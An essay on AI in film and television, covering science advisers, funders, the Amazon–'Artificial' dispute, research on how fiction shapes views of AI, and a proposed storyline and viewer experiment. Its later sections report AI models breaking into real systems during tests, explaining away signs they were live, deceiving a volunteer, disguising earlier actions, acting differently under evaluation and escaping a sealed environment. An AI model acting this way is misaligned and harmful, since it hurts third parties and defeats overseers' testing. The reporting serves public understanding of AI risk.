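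The organisers mainly wanted variety and futures that people might want to live in, and the rule had little to do with accuracy. It would have excluded *Ex Machina* both because Ava may be a person and because she kills to escape. It would also have excluded any scene about the dangers of advanced AI, however well the evidence supported it. A rule meant to make scenes accurate would have banned unsupported claims, whether hopeful or frightening.

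A workshop could reasonably adopt such a rule. Suppose that 15 of the 20 films about AI released in a year show it as a threat. If a program adds five AI films that don't, the share falls from 75% to 60%, and audiences see more of what AI might do. But it is hard to say whether 60% reflects the real risk more accurately. Someone who wants television patients to survive CPR at a realistic rate can look up hospital records, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

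Even with the rule, the writers made AI the source of the trouble. In one scene a frustrating chatbot stands in the way of justice, and in another AI has driven people into separate virtual worlds. Levent observes that a good story needs conflict and that AI "justifies the tension" in these worlds without being the villain. The rule got rid of the killer robots and may have directed writers towards gradual social harms that films usually neglect.

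Levent also reports a worry that avoiding dystopias could turn the stories into propaganda for AI. Thickstun had arrived hoping for more positive stories. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025), he recalled someone saying it was hard to write them without feeling like "a shill" for AI companies. He said the remark struck him, and he came to think that forcing hope into a story that doesn't lead there produces propaganda. Barthes suggested aiming for truthful stories instead.

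The workshop may have affected the researchers more than the public. Thickstun came to sympathize with screenwriters who get technology wrong after seeing how easily drama takes precedence over accuracy. Another researcher, Kanishk Gandhi, said writing a scene had helped him imagine the promising and worrying possibilities of his work. Barthes and the writer Alexander Weinstein met there and began discussing a film about AI.

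### What advisers and funders stand to gain

The Future of Life Institute lobbies governments about the risks of AI, so it benefits when viewers take those risks seriously. Google sells AI and benefits when people feel comfortable with it. Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* quotes the *Los Angeles Times* as reporting that the company's short films are meant to "portray AI in a less nightmarish light". In its own, more neutral announcement, Google invites thrillers as well as dramas and asks for stories about the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines.

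Either organisation could give audiences a one-sided picture without putting a false statement in a script. If a campaign group paid only for accurate stories about killer drones, and a company only for accurate stories about grieving families, each film could pass a fact-check, but viewers' idea of AI would depend heavily on which organisation had more money. Medical dramas distort survival rates in a similar way, by choosing which patients to follow.

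The funders' aims are somewhat mixed. The Future of Life Institute has paid for hopeful stories, and *Sweetwater* deals with a use of AI that many people find disturbing. A company can also profit from a frightening film that makes its technology look powerful, as *The Lawnmower Man* did for virtual reality. Thickstun said investors who can't follow a scientist's pitch understand it once they have seen the technology in a film. After Barthes made *The Pod Generation*, about artificial wombs, someone from San Diego asked her how the device worked, and she had to explain that the prop was an empty shell.

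Researchers therefore have something to gain from any memorable film about their field, whatever its message. Many also have ties to AI companies. Shanahan was working for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by 2017, though he joined after advising on *Ex Machina*. A program that rejected everyone with such ties would lose many of the people who know the newest systems best, but if it relied only on company employees, it would have trouble finding anyone free to criticise their employer.

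Audiences can allow for a funder's interests only if they know who the funder is. The Future of Life Institute publishes the size of its grants, and Google attached its name to AI on Screen. Google's wider film initiative, 100 Zeros, also supported the independent horror film *Cuckoo*, but according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google did not seek publicity for its part, and the initiative's name appeared only in the credits.

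### Why Amazon's decision to drop *Artificial* is hard to explain

A company can also affect what audiences see by deciding whether to release a film. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which fired and reinstated him within days in 2023. Simon Rich wrote the screenplay and Andrew Garfield plays Altman (Heath, 2026, *New 'Artificial' trailer*). Amazon MGM, Amazon's film studio, developed the $40 million production and planned to release it in early 2027.

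In late February 2026, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Four months later, Amazon's studio dropped the nearly finished film *Artificial*, which had reportedly already had test screenings (Knapp, *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*, 2026). Amazon's stated reason was that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio" (ABC News, *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*, 2026).

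That statement doesn't explain why another studio would serve the film better. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, writes that Amazon's executives dropped the film because of the company's ties with OpenAI, but gives no source. Amazon's investment in OpenAI was 1,250 times the film's budget, so it had an obvious reason not to offend its new partner. But that motive and the suggestive timing don't establish why the executives dropped the film. Fuster (2026), in *Netflix, Focus Pull Out of Chase for Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'*, reports that Netflix and Focus Features also withdrew from talks about the film within days, and their reasons aren't known either.

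Neon, an independent distributor, bought the worldwide rights at the end of June. The film premiered at the New York Film Festival in October, and 92% of its first 12 reviews were positive (Dellinger, 2026, *The Reviews Are In*). Neon will release it in American cinemas on Christmas Day, slightly earlier than Amazon had planned, and in Britain and Ireland on 22 January 2027 (Hibbs, 2026, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*). Amazon's withdrawal therefore hasn't kept the film from the public, although a smaller distributor may reach fewer people.

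Unlike *Ex Machina*, *Artificial* portrays real people, which makes its account hard to check impartially. Bogen describes Garfield's Altman as scheming and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as the hero who tries to stop a dangerous technology. The people who could best check the film's account took part in the events, and each has a reputation to protect. An outside researcher could judge what the film implies about AI, but not whether the private conversations happened as shown.

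## What fiction about AI does to viewers' beliefs

The organisers of Stanford's workshop thought that films about hostile machines influence how people think about AI. People often claim that films like *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence computer called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, have made the public wrongly afraid of AI. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, has argued that thinking about AI in terms of killer robots is dangerous. The political science website Good Authority quotes his reason, that "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make" about how AI should operate.

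Finn's worry is plausible, but the claim about *The Terminator* is both that films make people more afraid of AI and that this fear is mistaken. A film could also frighten people about a real danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The researchers could be wrong, but by their estimates a takeover is neither certain nor impossible, so people can be too frightened of AI or not frightened enough.

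### An experiment on "killer robots"

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the first part of the claim in the case of autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to scare people.

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions, which reminded them of science fiction, before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views.

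Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans. Carpenter and Young conclude in Good Authority that science fiction may influence fans but has no measurable effect on everyone else.

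The overall result is good evidence that campaigners don't create opposition just by saying "killer robots", but weaker evidence about the effect of the films. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small effect. More importantly, people may have been watching films about robots for decades. If those films had already made everyone more wary, a one-minute reminder might add nothing.

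The result for fans is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose at random who got the reminder, but not who had seen dozens of science fiction films. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy stories in which it goes wrong. The reminder's effect on fans avoids this problem, but researchers who test several subgroups are more likely to find an effect by chance.

Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. This suggests that many had reasons of their own, although people don't always know where they got an idea. Someone can also oppose autonomous weapons because they might shoot the wrong person, without fearing that AI will take over the world.

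### What surveys of science fiction viewers found

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of science fiction people watched was unrelated to their support for AI in March 2020 and to how much that support changed over about the next six months. The study surveyed 1,936 American adults and questioned 1,205 of them again at the end of that period. If films were making the public afraid of AI, people who watched more science fiction should have been less supportive of it.

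The first survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, or fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. People who mentioned fictional AI were about as supportive of real AI as everyone else. A larger group, 13%, mentioned dangers such as surveillance, job losses or machines taking over. Some of them may have got the idea from a film without naming it, but people who watched more science fiction weren't more likely to mention dangers.

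Brewer and colleagues did find links between science fiction and support for AI in some groups. The table shows the support their model predicted in the second survey, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
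| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who kept up with technology news, science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI, but among those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, they were much less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, made friendly fictional machines seem believable and hostile ones exaggerated. Conversations may have done the opposite because frightening machines are more fun to talk about. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't ask what people had read or said. Together, the three interactions in the model explained less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes, so they are a poor basis for a communication strategy.

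Other evidence points more clearly towards enthusiasm. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about copying human minds onto computers and making other planets habitable, two technologies that don't yet exist. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. After adjustment for age, politics and other differences, support for copying minds was about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale among the most frequent viewers than among the least frequent. Viewers who felt more absorbed in science fiction were also more supportive of making planets habitable and more likely to expect both technologies.

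Some of this fiction is grim, such as the *Black Mirror* episode in which a man keeps copied minds as prisoners and servants. Kirby argues that fictional technologies can win support for real ones even in a frightening story, which would explain why viewers still want the technology. But people who are excited about futuristic technology probably choose to watch more science fiction.

### Why the surveys can't settle the question

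Selection bias could explain a link between watching science fiction and supporting AI, but it could also hide a real effect. Suppose that science fiction fans would rate their support for AI at 3.0 out of 4 if they had never seen the films, and that everyone else rates it at 2.6. If the films lowered fans' support by 0.4 points, both groups would be at 2.6 and a survey would find no difference. If the films lowered it by only 0.2 points, fans would still be more supportive than other people, at 2.8.

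Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people in March and October 2020, but most adults had seen films about AI long before the first survey. If *The Terminator* changed someone's mind in 1984, the two surveys might have recorded no change in their opinion.

This may be why reviewers of the research disagree. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) counts *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) among the works arguing that negative portrayals strongly and directly affect the public. By contrast, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, describes the effect on ordinary people as complex and heavily dependent on context.

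### What changes when people watch a film

Experiments can avoid the problem that people choose what they watch. In one that Brewer and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of either menacing fictional machines, such as Skynet, or friendly helper robots, along with a text presenting AI as either progress or a danger. Support for AI was highest among those who saw friendly robots with the hopeful text and lowest among those who saw menacing machines with the frightening text. But still pictures are very different from films, and part of the difference in support came from the text.

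Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a would-be time traveller. Students found the two films equally absorbing. Afterwards they rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, and how willing they would be to use one.

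Students who saw the robot film rated their idea of care robots one point clearer on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. They were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had so few students that it could also have missed a moderate effect.

Appel and colleagues still argue that science fiction makes people more accepting of a new technology. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their values and to be more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the films, not how clear an idea students had afterwards. Students who already liked robots might have reported both a clear idea of them and a willingness to use one. Appel and colleagues also suggest that seeing a technology more clearly can put some people off it,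 which would help explain why average willingness hardly changed.

The measure of clarity also has a weakness, because students said whether they could name several chores a robot could do for an elderly person without having to name any. The robot in the film is fictional, so a viewer could feel well informed and still be wrong about what real care robots can do. A film about advanced AI could leave people with the same false confidence.

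Viewers may be somewhat less likely to learn false facts from science fiction than from realistic stories. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from fantastic stories to answer real-world questions, but less often than they used information from ordinary stories. A story about a starship may therefore mislead people less than a thriller set in a present-day AI laboratory. That makes accuracy more important in realistic films, which are the ones advisers are most likely to work on.

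### What dystopian stories make people think is justified

A frightening story can also change people's opinions about how to respond to a danger. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested this in three experiments. Some people were randomly assigned to read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite makes teenagers fight to the death, and watch scenes from the film, while others saw nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions would be against a government that people considered unjust.

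| Average rating, three experiments combined | *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made violence seem more acceptable but had no effect on views of civil disobedience, which most people already accepted. It also didn't reduce trust in politicians, although critics often say dark fiction makes people cynical. These figures are average ratings, so they don't mean that 27% of people supported armed rebellion. Most people who saw the story still gave violence a low score.

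Jones and Paris tested two other explanations for the effect. In one experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, so violence on screen wasn't enough. In another, they compared the fictional story with real news reports about protesters in Thailand facing tear gas and water cannons. They report in Good Authority that the news had little effect, while people who saw the story were more willing to justify violence. But the gaps between those people and the ones who saw nothing were only about 5 points and could be due to chance.

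The researchers used extracts, asked for opinions straight afterwards and didn't study AI. Still, their results suggest that viewers can pick up a story's moral as well as its portrayal of the danger. The heroes of *Terminator 2* (1991) blow up a company's laboratory to stop Skynet being built. Scenes like this could make sabotage seem more justified without changing how likely viewers think a disaster is. Nobody appears to have tested this, but an adviser who cares about public debate should consider how the characters solve the problem as well as how the AI works.

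### When a real danger sounds like a film

Films may also make people less worried about AI, because a real warning can remind them of a far-fetched plot. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025, after ChatGPT had made AI part of everyday life. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the students expected to happen.

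Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A survey that measures only how many films people have watched would miss this kind of influence.

Students easily described machine uprisings and dictatorships, often just by naming a film. The good futures they described were vaguer and more modest, with robots doing the washing-up and homes that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They argue that people need more detailed hopeful stories in order to discuss what they want from AI. Stanford's organisers hoped to provide something close to this.

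But most students didn't expect the bad futures to happen as films show them. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought it exaggerates real problems. Many thought the worst scenarios were possible only in 100 to 200 years. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

These interviews are strong evidence against the idea that viewers believe whatever a film predicts. People may also dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film, a problem that critics of *The Terminator* usually overlook. Someone who hears that an AI system might resist being switched off may think of Skynet and stop listening. Vicsek and Pinter raise this possibility but didn't measure how often it happens, and their small group of students can't represent the public.

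The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness, and some worried that AI was taking over creative work. A few thought AI's rapid progress made science fiction more believable, while others thought using AI had exposed the genre's exaggerations. Results from 2018 or 2020 may therefore not apply to audiences who use AI every day.

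Vicsek and Pinter also worry that dramatic but remote dangers distract people from present problems such as biased algorithms. People disagree about how remote those dangers are, and the evidence for distraction is weak. In a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of the harm it already does, according to the University of Zurich. The study looked at warnings rather than films, but its result gives film-makers little reason to avoid long-term risks for fear of distracting viewers from present ones.

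### Humanlike language and direct warnings

Some critics think the problem starts with wording. If a script says that an AI "thinks" or "decides", viewers might imagine a human mind inside the machine. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), participants read articles about either chatbots' underlying models or the systems that recommend videos and products. Some read versions with humanlike wording, while others read versions that replaced, for example, a phrase about how models "think" with one about the mechanisms behind them.

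The wording made little or no difference to most opinions, including who was to blame when AI caused harm and whether AI would replace human workers. In a separate group, 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had less confidence in safety testing and a less positive view of AI's effect on society. It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing control.

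The result on society's view of AI is more reliable, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. Hou and colleagues could have checked this by comparing these readers with those who read the neutral articles, but they tested only whether the change in answers differed from zero.

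The experiment suggests that it may matter more for an adviser to correct what an AI does in the plot than to correct a character who says the AI "wants" something. But participants read for less than an hour, and a film can make a machine seem human much more strongly than a verb can. Viewers of *Ex Machina* see a human actor's face, and the private smile that Shanahan wanted to remove probably affects them more than any technical term in the script.

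### Fear of AI and understanding of its risks

Two people can be equally afraid of AI for different reasons. One may think that a computer will become conscious, hate humanity and build an army of robots. The other may think that a highly capable system could cause a disaster by pursuing a goal its makers never intended, without being conscious or hating anyone. Both would get the same score on a survey that asks only how worried they are. But the first might feel safe with a chatbot that is polite and has no body, while the second would want to know how its makers had tested it.

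Most of the research measures fear, support or willingness to use a technology. Even a study that directly measures views on catastrophic risk may not measure how well people understand it. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why he thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and were able to match both sets of answers for 89 people.

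Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. This group also gained the most confidence in its answers. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

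These people had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and some may have given higher answers because they had just heard the speaker argue for them. Even without these problems, the questions couldn't show whether the audience had learned anything, because none required people to explain how AI might cause a disaster or what could prevent one. A newcomer who moves from 50% to 70% may have understood a new argument or simply trusted a confident speaker.

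To test understanding, researchers can use written answers to see which risks people recognise and how they reason about them. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) asked participants to write an email to regulators about facial recognition, explore either a new visual guide to its uses or an ordinary dashboard, and then complete a second written task. For a film about advanced AI, researchers could ask viewers whether a system must be conscious to be dangerous, or why switching it off might be difficult.

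No study appears to have asked viewers such questions before and after a film or series about AI. Without one, nobody can tell whether a film that makes people more worried about AI also improves their understanding of it or worsens it, as *The Day After Tomorrow* seems to have done with viewers' understanding of the climate.

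## How advice on advanced AI risk could be given and tested

A study could test whether a film about AI leaves viewers better informed, but someone would first have to decide which answers are right. Doctors knew how often treatment protects a baby from HIV, so the writers of *Grey's Anatomy* could put the figure in dialogue. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI.

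### Why AI is harder than HIV or heat

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned in a series of lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems run the world as humans do now and nobody has the power to stop them. A week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation board, on which he sits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

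Three weeks before the lectures, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published a calmer conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

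Christiano and METR could both be right, because METR assessed models that existed in July, while Christiano was talking about models companies might build over the next three years. If one scientist in a film calls the risk low and another calls it high, the film should make clear which systems and years each one means.

Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Fortune quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". He thought experts could agree only that it was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%.

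Better evidence may not settle the matter soon. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Good results on a company's safety tests could mean only that training has taught a model to pass them. Some of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

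The choice of adviser therefore matters more than it does in medicine. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The academics saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. A writer advised by one of them might produce a more reassuring script than a writer advised by Christiano.

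Facts about AI also go out of date quickly. On 30 July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Six weeks later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a fourth incident and concluded that the models had behaved recklessly. An adviser who briefed a writer in August would have passed on an explanation that the company abandoned in September. Advice on a film may have to stay accurate for much longer, since *Contagion* reached cinemas two and a half years after Ian Lipkin became its adviser.

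Finally, viewers can do little to protect themselves from advanced AI, whereas someone who has watched an episode about a heatwave can drink water and check on an elderly neighbour. After a similar AI incident in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly advised organisations, in its *Incident Report*, to maintain basic cybersecurity and be careful with code from outsiders. These precautions help against hacking but would do little to stop an AI takeover.

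Most of what remains is political, and experts disagree about that too. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to Constantin, Christiano admits that few people share this view. An adviser who wrote Christiano's proposal into a hero's speech would be campaigning for a policy.

### Four kinds of content

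An adviser could deal with these problems by labelling each important claim in a script as one of four kinds.

| Kind of content | Example | What an adviser can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers | The claim is true |
| Documented incident | AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests | What the models did, and who reported it |
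| Contested forecast | AI systems will take over within three years | Some experts think this is likely, and others don't |
| Invention | A conscious computer plots revenge on its makers | The story follows its own rules |

Settled facts can give a writer useful material. AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in a lecture that they already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A character who must decide whether a model is safe has a problem if the model behaves well only during tests.

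Advisers should keep to what the models did when they describe documented incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). It is much harder to establish what a model believed. Anthropic has said that its July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had written.

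An adviser can't say how typical an incident is either. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 6 of the first 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, or about 4 in every 100,000. In AISI's tests, one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and a very hard task. Neither figure shows how often a model does this in ordinary use, so a true scene could still mislead viewers about the odds, as resuscitation scenes can.

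Advisers should also work from the original reports, because details change in the retelling. In the most serious AISI case, a model invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code. Field describes this attempt but leaves out that the volunteer refused. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but it counts the AISI case among incidents in which AI agents evaded containment. AISI stresses that the model never escaped its test environment.

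A contested forecast in a script needs a time period and a character who believes it. "There's a 10% chance of a takeover" means little without the number of years. A 10% risk in each of three years, for example, would give a total risk of 27% (1 − 0.9³). Another character can dispute the forecast, but the plot will usually prove one of them right. If machines take over in the last episode, viewers will remember that the pessimist was right. The writer can choose that ending, but an adviser shouldn't tell reporters that it's what the science predicts.

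With inventions, an adviser can still help to keep the story consistent, as Lipkin's team did with the virus in *Contagion*.

The labels need dates, because a claim can move from one category to another. AISI notes that, until recently, AI models deceiving people to complete a task had been largely theoretical. In July 2026, this behavior was documented in a real incident. An adviser should check the labels again before filming and shortly before broadcast, while dialogue can still be re-recorded.

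### A storyline based on Anthropic's test incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. Anthropic discovered the first three when it searched old records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

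An episode could begin with that search. An engineer at an AI company reads the record of a test from months earlier and realises that the business in it is real. She then has to telephone its owner, who does not know that anything happened.

A script could take its central scene from the record, with an actor reading the AI's words aloud and no need for a menacing robot. Early in its test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that if it was on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the worry, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. The plan led to harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

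The episode should leave out how the model broke in, because those details don't help viewers understand what went wrong and might help someone copy the break-in. The lesson depends on four other details, and a small change to any of them for dramatic effect would reverse it.

| Detail to keep | What it teaches | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers told the model it was in a simulation | A model may act on false information from the people in charge | A villain orders a real attack |
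| Someone left the internet connected by mistake | An ordinary human error can make a test dangerous | The model breaks out of a sealed laboratory |
| The model saw signs that the internet was real and explained them away | A model can misread evidence in ways that let it continue its task | The model had no way of knowing |
| Investigators found no attempt to hide anything | A model can do harm without a secret plan | The model wipes the records and lies |

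Writers will probably be most tempted by the last change, because a liar makes a better villain. If they want deception, they can base the story on AISI's case, in which the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after it was challenged. But AISI had deliberately connected that model to the internet. An episode that combined the two cases would show a model that was misled about its surroundings and then hid what it had done, which neither organisation reported. Writers who want an escape can also use a real one, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment.

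A character can accurately say that investigators found no attempt to destroy evidence, but not that Mythos 5 always told the truth. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

Making the model blameless would be as misleading as making it a villain. If the model could not have known that the internet was real, the episode would be about a careless contractor, which is close to Anthropic's first explanation. But when Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An adviser from the company would have an interest in portraying the model as blameless, so the writers should also talk to someone outside it. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

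The incidents also offer a hopeful ending, because an unreleased Anthropic model identified its target as real and stopped its attack without being told to. But when researchers reran the test from various points, the model usually continued, so the real outcome may have been luck. In a final scene, the engineer could rerun the test and discover this too.

### A test of the advice

This storyline would suit an experiment because the adviser contributes a few identifiable details. The production would film most of the episode once and a handful of scenes twice, using the writers' last draft before the consultation for one version and the script after it for the other. Both versions would have the same cast, sets and music. Researchers would need the producers' agreement before the first call, because drafts are normally confidential. They should use the real draft, because writing a worse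 one would make the advice look better than it was.

The researchers would randomly assign people to one of the two versions and send them a link to watch at home. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the advice, and comparing them with a third group that watched an unrelated episode would show the effect of the story. The researchers would not survey anyone beforehand, because random assignment makes that unnecessary and people can learn the answers from the survey, as they did in the *90210* study.

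The questions should cover facts, mechanisms and odds:

- Have AI models broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests?
- Does an AI system have to be conscious or hostile to cause serious harm?
- Are experts' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover nearly all below 1%, nearly all above 50%, or spread widely?

The last question has a correct answer even though the forecast doesn't yet have one. The researchers should ask separately how worried people are, and shouldn't count either more or less worry as a success. They should also ask whether people enjoyed the episode. If the advised version is as enjoyable as the other, producers will have less reason to resist the next adviser.

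The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. If p₁ is the share who answer correctly after the unadvised version and p₂ the share after the advised one, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the advice made no difference, the experiment would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

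Suppose that the advice raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 35%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370 people per group

Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would take about 8,400 people per group. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a jump as large as the one after the HIV episode of *Grey's Anatomy*, from 15% to 61%, would take only about 14 people per group. But that jump came from a whole storyline, and changing a few scenes will almost certainly have a much smaller effect.

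If each participant cost $10, an experiment with two groups of 8,400 people would cost about $168,000, roughly as much as the Future of Life Institute's first grant to Hollywood, Health & Society. One with two groups of 1,370 would cost about $27,000. Filming the extra scenes would add to both totals.

Guessing makes the results harder to interpret. If a question has four possible answers and people who don't know choose at random, a quarter of them will be right by luck. A score of 30% would then mean that only about 7% of people knew the answer. A rise to 35% would mean that about 13% did, or twice as many. A "don't know" option would reduce the guessing.

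The researchers should choose one main question in advance, because with enough questions, chance alone will probably produce a difference on at least one. They should also test people again about six weeks later, because viewers in the KFF studies had forgotten much of what they had learned by then. If 30% of participants dropped out before the second test, each group would have to start with about 1,960 people to end with 1,370. The first questionnaire might help people remember the answers, so a better but more expensive design would question separate groups at each time, which would take about 5,500 people in total. Everyone who saw the unadvised version should get a correction at the end.

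Even a clear result would apply only to one adviser and one script. To learn whether advice on AI works in general, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several productions and publish all the results, including those where the advice made no difference.

### Whether fiction should carry expert messages

Some people would object to the whole project because viewers choose a drama for the story, and using their absorption in it to deliver a message takes advantage of them. Kirby and some participants in Stanford's workshop had similar misgivings. The objection is especially strong for AI, because experts disagree about the danger and many of them work for companies or campaign groups with something to gain.

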